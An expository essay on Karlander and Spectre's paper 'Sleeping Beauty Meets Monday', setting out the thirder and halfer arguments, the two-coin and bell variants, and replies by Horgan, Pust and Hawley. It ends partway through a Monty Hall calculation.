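# Karlander and Spectre's "Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday": how evidence depends on the way it is obtained

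## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the question of new evidence

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and rational belief. Researchers wake a woman either once or twice, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and make her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Most writers on the problem answer either 1/2 or 1/3. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein used the problem as an example in a 1997 paper, where they gave reasons for two different answers and chose neither. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had met similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, named it. Elga then argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which started the philosophical debate. By 2017, when the mathematician Peter Winkler surveyed the debate in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*,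 there were about a hundred articles on the problem.

*Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday* (Karlander and Spectre, *Synthese* 174(3), June 2010, pp. 397–412) also defends 1/3, but rejects Elga's concession that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes. The nearly identically titled *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monty Hall* is a 2011 blog post by Tanya Khovanova that poses a betting puzzle. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens and Ferreira, 2010) compares the Sleeping Beauty problem with Monty Hall, the game-show problem in which a host opens a door to show a goat. Karlander and Spectre do not discuss Monty Hall.

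### The experiment and its vocabulary

On Sunday the researchers explain the plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. On Monday they wake her briefly, whichever way the coin lands, and then put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of the waking. They wake her again on Tuesday if the coin lands tails, but let her sleep through the day if it lands heads. Nobody tells her what day it is, and a Tuesday waking would feel exactly like a Monday one. Elga points out that the puzzle requires only that Beauty believe the researchers' description of the set-up, so the drug need not be real.

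The researchers can toss the coin on Sunday or wait until Monday evening without changing the plan, since the result affects only what happens on Tuesday. This flexibility matters a good deal to the problem.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which obeys the rules of probability. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and nobody in the debate disputes this. A thirder holds that her credence on waking should be 1/3, and a halfer holds that it should still be 1/2. On waking she can be in any one of three situations:

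- heads, and today is Monday;
- tails, and today is Monday;
- tails, and today is Tuesday.

The two tails situations belong to the same course of events. In both, the coin lands tails and the researchers wake her twice. They differ only in where Beauty stands within that course of events, so the news that today is Tuesday rather than Monday is, in part, self-locating information: information about where or when one is. (It can carry ordinary information too. If today is Tuesday and she is awake, the coin landed tails.)

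Most of the argument turns on how credences should change. The standard Bayesian rule is conditionalization. On learning E, a person's new credence in a claim H should equal her old credence in H given E:

Pr_new(H) = Pr(H | E) = Pr(H and E) / Pr(E)

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who learns evidence E reduces their credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero. They then scale up their credences in the remaining possibilities, keeping the ratios between them the same, until they sum to 1. For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises their credence in each of two, four and six from 1/6 to 1/3.

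Conditionalization works less well for beliefs about the time. It never lowers a credence of 1, so a person who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon could never come to believe that noon had arrived. The same encyclopedia's entry on *Self-Locating Beliefs* reports a general consensus that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented to handle such changes. Beauty's case raises this problem regardless of the coin, because she is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday and has to give up that certainty by Monday.

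### Elga's route to 1/3

The quickest argument for 1/3 is to count wakings. If the researchers run the experiment 100 times, Beauty wakes about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings follow heads. So any particular waking seems to have a one-in-three chance of following heads. Halfers reply that one should count tosses, half of which land heads.

Betting arguments run into the same dispute. Winkler describes a bet in which Beauty loses $3 on heads and gains $2 on tails. If she takes it at every waking, she is equally likely to lose $3 or gain $4, so she should accept. If the researchers offered it only once per toss, she would be equally likely to lose $3 or gain $2, so she should refuse. The frequencies and payoffs are clear, but they do not settle which of them her credence should follow.

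Elga's main argument avoids the counting. It imagines Beauty learning one further fact on waking, and asks what she should then believe.

Suppose she learns that the coin landed tails. It is then either Monday or Tuesday. Nothing in her experience favours one over the other, and the same facts about the world hold on both days, so she should divide her credence equally:

Pr(Monday | Tails) = Pr(Tuesday | Tails)

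Multiplying both sides by Pr(Tails) gives

Pr(Tails and Monday) = Pr(Tails and Tuesday).

Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers could be waiting until the evening to toss the coin, and Elga argues that her credence should not depend on whether they wait. What she has to judge is therefore a future toss of a coin she knows to be fair:

Pr(Heads | Monday) = Pr(Tails | Monday)

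Multiplying by Pr(Monday) gives

Pr(Heads and Monday) = Pr(Tails and Monday).

All three situations thus have equal credence. Beauty must be in exactly one of them, so each gets 1/3. The coin lands heads in only one of them, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so a halfer must reject a premise. Lewis, the most prominent halfer, accepted that Beauty should divide her credence equally between Monday and Tuesday given tails. This premise rests on a weak principle of indifference that applies only to indistinguishable positions within a single possible world, and it does not determine how she should weigh heads against tails. A halfer therefore has to reject part of the Monday step, which contains two claims: that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 *after* she learns it is Monday, and that this later credence equals the credence in heads given Monday that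 she has *before* she learns it. Lewis denied the first claim, while other halfers accept it and deny the second.

### Lewis's answer and its price

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001, arguing for 1/2. He reasoned that Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2 and that only new relevant evidence should change it. She knew on Sunday that the researchers would wake her at least once, so waking gives her no new evidence that bears on the coin, and her credence should stay at 1/2. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls Lewis's rule about relevant evidence the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence and treats it as a special case of conditionalization, because a person who learns nothing relevant has nothing to update on.

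This argument is strong, and most people would give its answer before doing any algebra. The problem arises when Beauty learns what day it is.

If her credence in heads is 1/2, then heads-and-Monday has 1/2, because heads allows no Tuesday waking. Tails has the other 1/2, and the indifference principle that Lewis accepted splits it into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. So Pr(Monday) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. When somebody tells her that it is Monday and she conditionalizes,

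Pr(Heads | Monday) = Pr(Heads and Monday) / Pr(Monday) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Beauty now gives credence 2/3 to heads, even though she knows the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet.

Lewis accepted this consequence. He thought the news that it is Monday was evidence about the future, since it rules out a Tuesday waking, and that such evidence could justify Beauty in holding a credence that differs from the known chance. Few others have found this easy to accept. Winkler offers a parallel. Half the people who take a new sleeping pill sleep through the night; the other half wake once during the night and forget it by morning. Bob takes the pill and wakes in the morning. As Winkler reads Lewis's reasoning, Bob should conclude that the pill probably worked. That would be strange, because everyone wakes in the morning whether the pill works or not.

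Karlander and Spectre show how general the difficulty is. Since heads guarantees that any waking is a Monday waking, Pr(Monday | Heads) = 1, and Bayes' theorem reduces to

Pr(Heads | Monday) = Pr(Heads) / Pr(Monday).

Pr(Heads | Monday) equals 1/2 only if Pr(Monday) is twice Pr(Heads). Thirders meet this condition because they assign 2/3 to Monday and 1/3 to Heads. A halfer could meet it only by setting Pr(Monday) to 1, so that Beauty wakes up certain that it is Monday. She has no obvious reason to be certain, since a Tuesday waking would feel the same.

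Lewisian halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking and should rise to 2/3 when she conditionalizes on learning that it is Monday. Double halfers reject this increase and hold that her credence should stay at 1/2. The table gives the usual credences for each position.

| Position | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
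|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last entry in the double halfer's row does not follow from the first three by conditionalization, although the row looks the most appealing at first. Double halfers therefore have to say that the rule fails for this kind of news, or that learning it is Monday differs in some way from the bare fact that it is Monday. Winkler lists several attempts at each response. According to Ackermans, most published positions are thirder, though this is weak evidence in a debate where people mostly publish when they have an objection.

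### The No New Evidence Principle

Elga agreed with Lewis that Beauty gains no new evidence on waking. He said a person receives new information when she gets evidence that rules out possible worlds she had not already ruled out. Waking rules out no world, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once whether the coin landed heads or tails. She also has not suffered any mental mishap by the time she wakes on Monday, because the researchers give her the forgetting drug only afterwards.

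On Elga's account, a perfectly rational person moves from 1/2 to 1/3 with no new information and no malfunction. Elga himself concluded that Beauty can be certain on Sunday that her credence on Monday will be 1/3, and yet should not adopt 1/3 on Sunday. This contradicts Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, according to which people should match their present credences to those they are sure they will rationally have later.

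What justifies the change, if evidence does not? Elga's explanation is that Beauty has begun to count her position in time as relevant to the coin. On waking, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 1/2, and her credence in heads given that it is Tuesday is 0. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is:

(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3

Karlander and Spectre find this unsatisfactory, as Frank Arntzenius and Ruth Weintraub did before them, and the complaint seems fair. A Lewisian halfer also treats the day as relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 2/3 given Monday and 0 given Tuesday. Since her credence is 3/4 that it is Monday and 1/4 that it is Tuesday, her overall credence in heads is 1/2, the same as on Sunday. The day's new relevance therefore does not by itself force any change. Elga gets 1/3 because of the particular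 numbers he uses, and those come from the argument whose surprising result he is trying to explain.

Karlander and Spectre frame the difficulty using what they call the No New Evidence Principle, according to which a person has warrant for changing her credence in a proposition only if she has received new relevant evidence or information. They read "evidence" broadly, to include the discovery that one has made a mistake and evidence that one's beliefs do not fit together. Even so, the principle is false if Elga is right that Beauty learns nothing, because she would have the same evidence on Sunday and on Monday, yet rationality would require a different credence on each day. They regard this as a serious drawback, since the principle is close to the ordinary advice to proportion belief to evidence.

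Elga's answer seems to break the No New Evidence Principle. Lewis's answer respects it, but seems to break the rule that a person should give equal credence to the two outcomes of a fair toss. Because both rules look basic and giving up either is unappealing, Karlander and Spectre call the case a paradox rather than merely a problem.

Karlander and Spectre slightly overstate the dilemma, since one can keep both rules, as double halfers do, by giving up conditionalization on the news that it is Monday. They do not discuss this option when they set out the paradox, and it would hardly suit them, because they want to reach their answer by ordinary Bayesian means.

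Karlander and Spectre argue, against both Elga and Lewis, that Beauty does gain potentially new and relevant information when she wakes. On their account, she can now pick out a particular day as "this day", and she learns that the researchers wake her on it. Weintraub made a related proposal in 2004, that the new information is simply that Beauty is now awake. If some such proposal is right, the change from 1/2 to 1/3 is an ordinary response to evidence, and a thirder can keep the No New Evidence Principle. This requires a broader notion of information than Elga's, because learning that the researchers have woken her on *this* day still rules out no possible world.

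## What Beauty learns on waking and how it yields one third

Beauty knows on Sunday that the researchers will wake her on Monday, so it is hard to see what she could learn when she wakes on Monday. Karlander and Spectre approach this difficulty through a variant of the experiment that avoids it, because there is no day on which she is certain to wake.

### Two coins

The researchers toss two fair coins. If the second lands heads, they wake Beauty once, on Monday if the first landed heads and on Tuesday if it landed tails. If the second lands tails, they wake her on both days.

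| First coin | Second coin | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | awake | asleep |
| Heads | Tails | awake | awake |
| Tails | Heads | asleep | awake |
| Tails | Tails | awake | awake |

As in the original experiment, Beauty knows on Sunday that she will wake at least once. But each day has only a 3/4 chance of being what Karlander and Spectre call an experiment waking-day, a day of the experiment on which the researchers wake her. When she wakes on Monday and thinks "this day is an experiment waking-day", she knows something about Monday that she could not have known beforehand, even though she doesn't know that the day is Monday. Philosophers call such knowledge *de re*, meaning that it is about a particular thing, however the knower identifies it.

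If a challenger tells Beauty that she has learned nothing, since she knew she would wake, she can answer that if he now told her only the name of the day, she could rule out one pair of results. On a Monday, the coins cannot have landed tails and then heads. (A footnote in the paper gives two heads as the excluded pair, but by the paper's table two heads would have her awake on Monday.) She could not rule out this pair from the name of the day alone, so she must already have had some information about the day.

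Karlander and Spectre do not work out a credence for this variant, but it is easy to calculate. Each day has a 1/2 chance of being a waking-day if the second coin landed heads, and is certain to be one if it landed tails. So Beauty's credence that the second coin landed heads should be (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 1/3. Her credence that today is Monday does not affect this result, because the two days are alike. The original experiment lacks this symmetry, which causes most of the difficulties discussed below.

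With one coin, Monday is certain to be a waking-day, so on Monday that fact is not new to Beauty. Karlander and Spectre answer that *for all Beauty knows* her information is new, because today might be Tuesday, and she did not already know that Tuesday would be a waking-day. They describe her as having information about "this day" and information about the days of the calendar, but being unable to connect the two. Her credences should reflect how probable each way of connecting them is.

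Karlander and Spectre also describe the change as a loss. On Sunday Beauty knew that she did not know, of Tuesday, that it was a waking-day. On Monday she no longer knows this, because today might be Tuesday, in which case she does know of Tuesday that it is a waking-day. They grant that people often lose knowledge without having any reason to change their credences. They think Beauty's case is special because she knows which two days she might be referring to and can work out the probabilities. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the calculation. "Potentially new" information is an odd category, and the two-coin case alone does not show that it should change anyone's credence.

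Weintraub (2004) had already used coloured lights to illustrate her own proposal in *Sleeping Beauty*. Burock (2022) describes the case in full in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*. Beauty sees three flashes and forgets each one. If the coin landed heads, one flash is red and two are green; if tails, two are red and one is green. When she sees red, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because a red flash is twice as probable on tails.

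Karlander and Spectre acknowledge the resemblance to their two-coin case and say that they follow Weintraub in treating the waking state as the crucial information, but they express it with a different sentence. Weintraub uses "I am awake now", which Beauty also accepts on Sunday, when it gives her no reason to doubt heads. Karlander and Spectre use "Today is an experiment waking-day", which she firmly rejects on Sunday. They concede that the difference is not deep, since "now" refers to a different time on each occasion.

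### The calculation

On waking, Beauty introduces the name d for "this day". If it is Monday, d names Monday, even though she cannot tell. Let Wd be the claim that d is an experiment waking-day. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr_new(Tails) = Pr(Tails | Wd) = Pr(Tails) × Pr(Wd | Tails) / Pr(Wd).

Since d can only be Monday or Tuesday, the denominator is

Pr(Wd) = Pr(d = Monday) × Pr(Wd | d = Monday) + Pr(d = Tuesday) × Pr(Wd | d = Tuesday).

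The values are as follows:

- Pr(Tails) = 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty has not yet taken her waking into account.
- Pr(Wd | Tails) = 1, because after tails the researchers wake her on both days.
- Pr(Wd | d = Monday) = 1, because they wake her on Monday whatever happens.
- Pr(Wd | d = Tuesday) = 1/2, because they wake her on Tuesday only after tails.
- Pr(d = Monday) = Pr(d = Tuesday) = 1/2. This is the value that needs defending.

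Putting them in gives

Pr(Tails | Wd) = (1/2) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3,

and so 1/3 for heads. There is one tacit assumption. The 1/2 for Tuesday is right only if the day and the coin are independent before Beauty takes her waking into account.

Karlander and Spectre work out only this case, but the same steps give a formula for any prior. Let m be her prior credence that d is Monday. Then Pr(Wd) = m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2. Heads makes d a waking-day only if d is Monday, so Pr(Heads and Wd) = m/2, and

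Pr(Heads | Wd) = (m/2) / ((1 + m)/2) = m / (1 + m).

If Beauty's prior that it is Monday, m, is 1/2, the calculation gives a credence in heads of 1/3. A prior of 3/4 gives 3/7, and even 9/10 gives 9/19, or about 0.47. The credence reaches 1/2 only when m = 1. Karlander and Spectre point out that a halfer who uses the calculation must therefore start out certain that it is Monday, a prior they call entirely unwarranted.

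The formula also implies, though the paper does not mention it, that Beauty's credence on waking that it is Monday is 2m/(1 + m), which is always twice her credence in heads. So whatever her prior, her credence in heads will be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday, and never Lewis's awkward 2/3. But no value of m produces Lewis's credences on waking either, which are 3/4 for Monday and 1/2 for heads. Lewis is therefore not committed to being certain that it is Monday. He would have to reject the calculation at an earlier step, most naturally by denying that Wd was ever uncertain.

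### BELL, COGNIZER and the prior for Monday

The prior is supposed to be Beauty's credence on Monday before she takes her waking into account. In the original experiment she has almost no time, perhaps none, to hold it. Karlander and Spectre use two further variants to separate the prior from the waking.

Karlander and Spectre credit John Hawthorne with the case BELL, in which Beauty is awake on both days but does not know which day it is, because the researchers erase her memory on Monday night. At 6 p.m. on Monday a bell rings however the coin landed. At 6 p.m. on Tuesday it rings only if the coin landed tails. All afternoon Beauty can refer to "this day" and wonder whether the bell will ring on it. Her credence that it will is 3/4. When she hears it, she conditionalizes, and her credence in tails becomes 2/3. The arithmetic is the same as before, but here she plainly has a prior for several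 hours before she hears the bell. Burock, a halfer, accepts all of this and denies only that BELL is analogous to the original case, because Beauty could notice that the bell had not rung but could never notice herself sleeping through Tuesday.

In COGNIZER, the reasoner is an outsider who knows that today is Monday but not whether the experiment began on Saturday night or Sunday night. Somebody tells her that the subject is awake. If the experiment began on Sunday night, the subject was certain to be awake today. If it began on Saturday night, today is the second day, so the coin must have landed tails. With equal priors for the two starting times, she too arrives at a probability of 2/3 for tails. Nobody could object that she had no prior, because her reasoning does not depend on her own waking.

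COGNIZER is also meant to diagnose the mistake of letting the prior favour Monday because Beauty is awake. Her credence in Monday should end up at 2/3, but the prior should not already take her being awake into account. The mistake is tempting because she refers to a waking-day and works out how probable it was that she would be able to do so at the same moment, although these are different tasks.

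Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, describes a similar outsider, a prince who has lost track of the day and walks into the laboratory. If each waking lasts an hour, Beauty is awake for one hour in 48 after heads and two in 48 after tails, so the prince should lower his credence in heads to 1/3 if he finds her awake. Walleghem adds that Beauty seems to learn nothing relevant to the coin from the visit, which suggests that her credence was already 1/3. This supports the thirder, though a halfer can reply that the prince might have found her asleep.

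None of this shows that m should be 1/2. Karlander and Spectre's main test is to reverse the days, so that the researchers wake Beauty on Tuesday however the coin lands and on Monday only after tails. Someone who felt that Monday was the likelier day in the original may now feel that Tuesday is. If so, she has let the waking influence her prior. If Monday still seems likelier, she is probably just favouring the day that comes first, which is no reason to think it likelier. The test is good at exposing bias, but it works by removing reasons for an unequal prior, and some principle is still needed to justify 1/2.

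Karlander and Spectre can support their prior with the indifference principle that Lewis himself accepted. As a referee pointed out to them, heads-and-Monday and heads-and-Tuesday belong to the same possible world, and so do the two tails situations, so Beauty should divide her credence equally within each pair. This seems right for BELL. It is less clear for the original problem, because the principle covers situations that are subjectively indistinguishable, and someone awake on Monday can easily tell that she is not asleep on Tuesday. The principle therefore applies only if one has already agreed to set aside the fact that Beauty is awake. Karlander and Spectre allow that someone with independent grounds for another prior should reach another answer, and claim only that nothing in the story supplies such grounds.

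Burock raises a different objection to the prior. Suppose that after heads Beauty sleeps for seven days following her Monday waking, and nothing changes after tails. Heads now covers eight days and tails two. If she spreads her prior evenly over the ten days, her prior for heads is 4/5, which is absurd for a fair coin. If she keeps heads at 1/2, each heads day gets 1/16 and each tails day 1/4, and on waking her credence in heads drops to (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/9. Adding more days of sleep after heads would lower that credence towards zero.

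This would be a bad result, because on learning that it was Monday, Beauty would have credence 1/5 in heads for a fair coin that the researchers might not even have tossed. It comes from letting the coin influence the prior for the day. In Karlander and Spectre's calculation, d ranges only over the days on which Beauty might be awake, so extra days of sleep make no difference. She could also count the same eight calendar days for heads and tails, giving each of the sixteen combinations of coin and day a prior of 1/16. Three of those are experiment wakings, one after heads, so the answer is again 1/3. A thirder can therefore keep her answer if she treats the day as independent of the coin. That fits how we ordinarily treat coins and calendars, but it is an extra assumption, and it is easy to miss when heads and tails both have two days.

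### Horgan's four cases

*Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (Horgan 2007) reaches 1/3 by almost the same route. Horgan had first argued for it in 2004, but Karlander and Spectre do not cite him. On his account, Beauty learns "I am awakened today by the experimenters". She first sets this aside, along with the fact that she is awake. The rest of her information leaves four possibilities, to which she gives equal preliminary probabilities. She then updates these on the fact that she was awakened today.

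| Possibility | Leaving out the waking | Taking it into account |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Karlander and Spectre's numbers imply the same table. They also explain how Beauty comes to have a day to reason about, whereas Horgan simply uses the word "today". Horgan is more candid about the updating, which he calls synchronic because the preliminary probabilities do not belong to an earlier time. The four possibilities arise only once Beauty has woken and lost track of the day.

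His paper also shows that the answer can depend on the word "today". Roger White proposed a version in which a device wakes Beauty only with probability c on each occasion when the original researchers would have woken her. White held that she should conditionalize on being awake at least once. The probability of this is c after heads and 2c − c² after tails, so her credence in heads is 1/(3 − c), which is 1/2 when c = 1 and approaches 1/3 as c shrinks. Horgan replies that she knows something stronger, that she is awake *today*. Each of the three waking possibilities then has preliminary probability c/4, so c cancels, as it does in Karlander and Spectre's calculation, and the answer is 1/3 whatever the value of c. The two camps therefore agree here about how to conditionalize but disagree about which proposition Beauty should conditionalize on.

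### Pust: a credence that Beauty could never hold

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, objects that Horgan neglects important facts about epistemic probability. Pust takes the probability of a claim for Beauty to be the credence that it would be rational for her to have in some situation she could be in. She cannot consider whether she is awake without having the information that she is conscious. "I am awake now" therefore has probability 1 whenever she can consider it, heads-and-Tuesday has probability 0, and she has no earlier, lower credence in being awake to update.

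Pust raised this objection against Horgan two years before Karlander and Spectre's paper appeared, but it also applies to their argument. If Pr(Wd) is already 1, then Pr(Tails | Wd) equals Pr(Tails), and waking does not change Beauty's credence in Tails. Karlander and Spectre consider the objection in general terms and offer three replies.

Karlander and Spectre suggest that the prior may be the credence Beauty would have if she had not yet taken her waking into account. Pust argues that she could not be in that state, so this reply needs independent support.

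BELL is meant to provide the support. People happen to reason only while awake, but Beauty might have been able to reason in her sleep, with a bell to tell her that the researchers counted the day as a waking-day. This reply is better because it shows that the link between having credences and having the evidence is an accident of Beauty's constitution, and that Wd is not certain in itself. But it also changes who Beauty is, so someone who thinks that Beauty's credences should depend on the situations actually open to her can accept everything about the sleeping reasoner and still deny that it applies to Beauty.

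The remaining reply, from a referee, is that on Sunday Beauty has a credence close to zero in "today is an experiment waking-day", and can conditionalize on that sentence when she wakes. Karlander and Spectre say that the calculation then works as before. It is hard to see how, because the calculation needs a prior of 1/2 that d is Monday, and on Sunday she is practically certain that today is neither Monday nor Tuesday. A tiny credence in the sentence does not determine how she should divide that credence among the possible days and results, and if it is exactly zero, conditionalizing on the sentence is undefined.

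Horgan's own answer is to treat the 1/4 as a degree of evidential support and give up the idea that it is anybody's credence. In a reply quoted by Hawley (2010) in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, he says that, relative to part of Beauty's information, heads-and-Tuesday has as much support as each of the other three possibilities, even though she would be unconscious if it were true. Horgan and Anna Mahtani later built this into a wider rule, "generalized conditionalization". Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, explains that the rule allows a person to bracket old evidence and then conditionalize on it, and to use possibilities that were not open to her beforehand.

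Karlander and Spectre need something like this rule. It may well be correct, since people do ask how strongly a fact they already know supports a theory. But it goes beyond conditionalizing on what one has just learned, so their claim to reach 1/3 "by standard Bayesian means" is too strong for the original experiment. Ackermans tries to avoid the problem by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings. She then has actual credences before anyone wakes her, 1/4 in each of the four possibilities, and being woken is ordinary new evidence.

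### Hawley: certainty that it is Monday

Hawley thinks that Beauty should be certain on waking that it is Monday, a value Karlander and Spectre dismiss. He lists their paper among his references but does not discuss it. His argument combines two premises. Elga's is that Beauty's credence in heads given Monday should be 1/2. Lewis's is that her credence in heads should also be 1/2 before anyone tells her the day, because she has learned nothing relevant. By the earlier formula for Pr(Heads | Monday), both can hold only if Pr(Monday) = 1.

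This makes him a halfer without Lewis's problems. On his view, Beauty gains no evidence about the coin when she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads never rises to 2/3. She also avoids a set of bets that guarantees a loss for Lewis's Beauty. On Sunday, Lewis's Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, having learned the day, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 if it lands heads. She considers both prices fair, but she loses $5 however the coin lands.

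Hawley's certainty that it is Monday is a credence *after* waking, while m is a prior. The credence after waking is 2m/(1 + m), which equals 1 only when m does. The value m = 1 follows from ordinary conditionalization, the fair coin and the view that Beauty learns nothing relevant, so calling it "entirely unwarranted" is too quick. But Karlander and Spectre deny the last premise, and they can argue in reverse that since Beauty should not be certain that it is Monday, she must have learned something.

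Hawley also tries to defend Beauty's certainty that it is Monday on independent grounds. Because the researchers erase her memory, she will have the same confidence on any Tuesday waking as she has on Monday. If she is sure that it is Monday, she is guaranteed to be right on Monday but risks being wrong on Tuesday, and this may be the best compromise open to her. He admits that measures of accuracy do not settle the matter, because some favour certainty and others do not. He also compares her doubts with scepticism about dreaming, arguing that people are rightly certain they are awake even though they cannot tell waking life from a sufficiently vivid dream. The comparison is weak because Beauty has been told about a specific mechanism that gives an even chance of a second waking with the same misleading memories, whereas ordinary people have no such information about their dreams.

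Hawley has a separate objection to Horgan. Suppose a poster hangs on the outside of Beauty's door, and the researchers take it down for the whole of Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Beauty sees it on Sunday and, Hawley says, remains certain throughout that it is there. That certainty alone rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so she does not need the fact that she is awake. But once she has lost track of the day, what she saw on Sunday no longer guarantees that the poster is there now. She can be sure of it because she is awake, which rules out the one situation in which it is missing. If she sets aside the fact that she is awake, she should also set aside her certainty about the poster, unless she already knows that it is Monday.

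BELL makes a prior of 1 for Monday look even worse. If Beauty were certain at noon that it was Monday, she would also be certain that the bell would ring at six. But if the coin lands heads, the bell stays silent on Tuesday, and she would have given that silence no chance. Hawley could answer that this never happens to her in the original experiment, since she sleeps through the only day that would prove her wrong. Giving that answer means rejecting BELL as a model of the original, as Burock does.

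## How the answer depends on the way a day is picked out

Karlander and Spectre treat Beauty's ability to say "this day" as evidence whose strength depends on how she came to have that ability. They use "reference protocol" for the procedure by which a person becomes able to pick out a particular thing, such as a day. They compare the ability to a measuring instrument that gives uncertain information. A smoke alarm is good evidence of fire only if it seldom sounds when there is no fire. Similarly, Beauty has to ask how likely it was, given heads and given tails, that she would be able to pick out a waking-day as she does.

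### Smith's children

Karlander and Spectre's main illustration is an old puzzle by Martin Gardner. A woman knows that Smith has two children and that at least one is a boy. In order of birth, the children are equally likely to be two boys, a boy and a girl, or a girl and a boy, so her credence that Smith has two boys is 1/3. She then meets Smith with a child whom he introduces as his son.

If Smith was equally likely to have either child with him, she was certain to meet a son if he has two boys, but had only a 1/2 chance if he has one of each. So

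Pr(two boys | she meets a son) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Now suppose Smith follows a custom that fathers never appear in public with their daughters. She was certain to meet a son whichever kind of family he has, so the meeting does not favour any of them, and her credence stays at 1/3. She can say "this child is a boy" in both cases, but it gives her a reason to change her mind only in the first.

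Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, find the same pattern in a stranger version of the two-child problem. The probability that a family has two boys is 13/27 if someone learns only that its two children include a boy born on a Tuesday, but 1/2 if they pick one of the children at random and find that the child is a boy born on a Tuesday.

A protocol can govern any kind of message, including one that doesn't involve picking something out. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) restates a principle he first defended in 1985: updating on a piece of information is legitimate only if a protocol had already specified it as one of the things the person might learn. Karlander and Spectre do not cite Shafer, though they mention one of his examples, the puzzle of the two aces. A dealer gives a player two cards from a four-card pack containing the ace and two of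 hearts and the ace and two of spades. If the player answers yes to "Do you have an ace?", the probability that she has both aces is 1/5. If she answers yes to "Do you have the ace of hearts?", it is 1/3.

The hard case is a player who says yes to the first question and then volunteers that she has the ace of hearts. If she would have named either ace at random when holding both, the probability that she holds both stays at 1/5. If she would always have named hearts when she could, it rises to 1/3. The dealer may not know which is true, and Shafer thinks people often cannot supply a probability model for everything they might have learned. Beauty knows more than most people do, because the researchers have told her exactly when they will wake her, but they have not told her how one day rather than another comes to be "this day".

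### The last waking-day

Karlander and Spectre also use reference protocols to respond to an objection to their whole argument. The objection is that Beauty already knows on Sunday that she will wake on Monday and be able to refer to a waking-day, so she could do the calculation in advance and lower her credence in heads before she goes to sleep.

It is tempting to reply that on Sunday she has no way to refer to the day. Karlander and Spectre do not rely on this, because she can invent one. Suppose the researchers toss the coin on Sunday morning and hide the result. Beauty lets l stand for the last day on which they will wake her, which is Monday after heads and Tuesday after tails. She does not know which day l is, but she does know Wl, the claim that l is an experiment waking-day. Everything seems to be in place for the same update:

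Pr(Tails | Wl) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

If Beauty picks out the day as the last waking-day, l, her credence does not change when she conditionalizes on Wl, the claim that l is a waking-day. In the calculation for "this day", the probability of a waking-day given Tuesday was 1/2. Here it is 1, because the last waking-day is a waking-day by definition. A referee made this point to Karlander and Spectre in terms of old evidence. Wl has probability 1 from the start, so conditionalizing on it has no effect. The name l also ties the day to the coin, whereas the calculation for "this day" needs them to be independent. If Beauty names the *first* waking-day instead, she knows that it is Monday, and again she has nothing to update on.

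Karlander and Spectre give much the same answer to a challenge based on van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. They say that any name Beauty can give Monday in advance comes with knowledge that blocks the update. This explains why she cannot conditionalize early, but under Reflection she should defer to her later credence however she will reach it. Their answer would be better if they added that Beauty will have lost track of the date by Monday, and that people need not defer to a later self who has lost information they still have.

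The comparison between l and "this day" is also imperfect, because the last waking-day is a waking-day by definition, while "this day" is one only as a matter of fact. But if Pust is right, Beauty's waking is just as certain whenever she can use the words "this day".

### Monty Hall as a protocol problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, X, Y and Z, with goats behind the other two. A contestant chooses X. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors, reveals a goat, and offers to let her switch. This time he opens Y.

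Most people first answer that X and Z are now equally likely, so switching makes no difference. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, recommend asking how likely the evidence was on each hypothesis. (This is Peter Lewis, not David.) If the car is behind Z, the host had to open Y. If it is behind Y, he could not have. If it is behind X, he had a choice, and q is the probability that he would choose Y. Then

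Pr(X | host opens Y) = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q).

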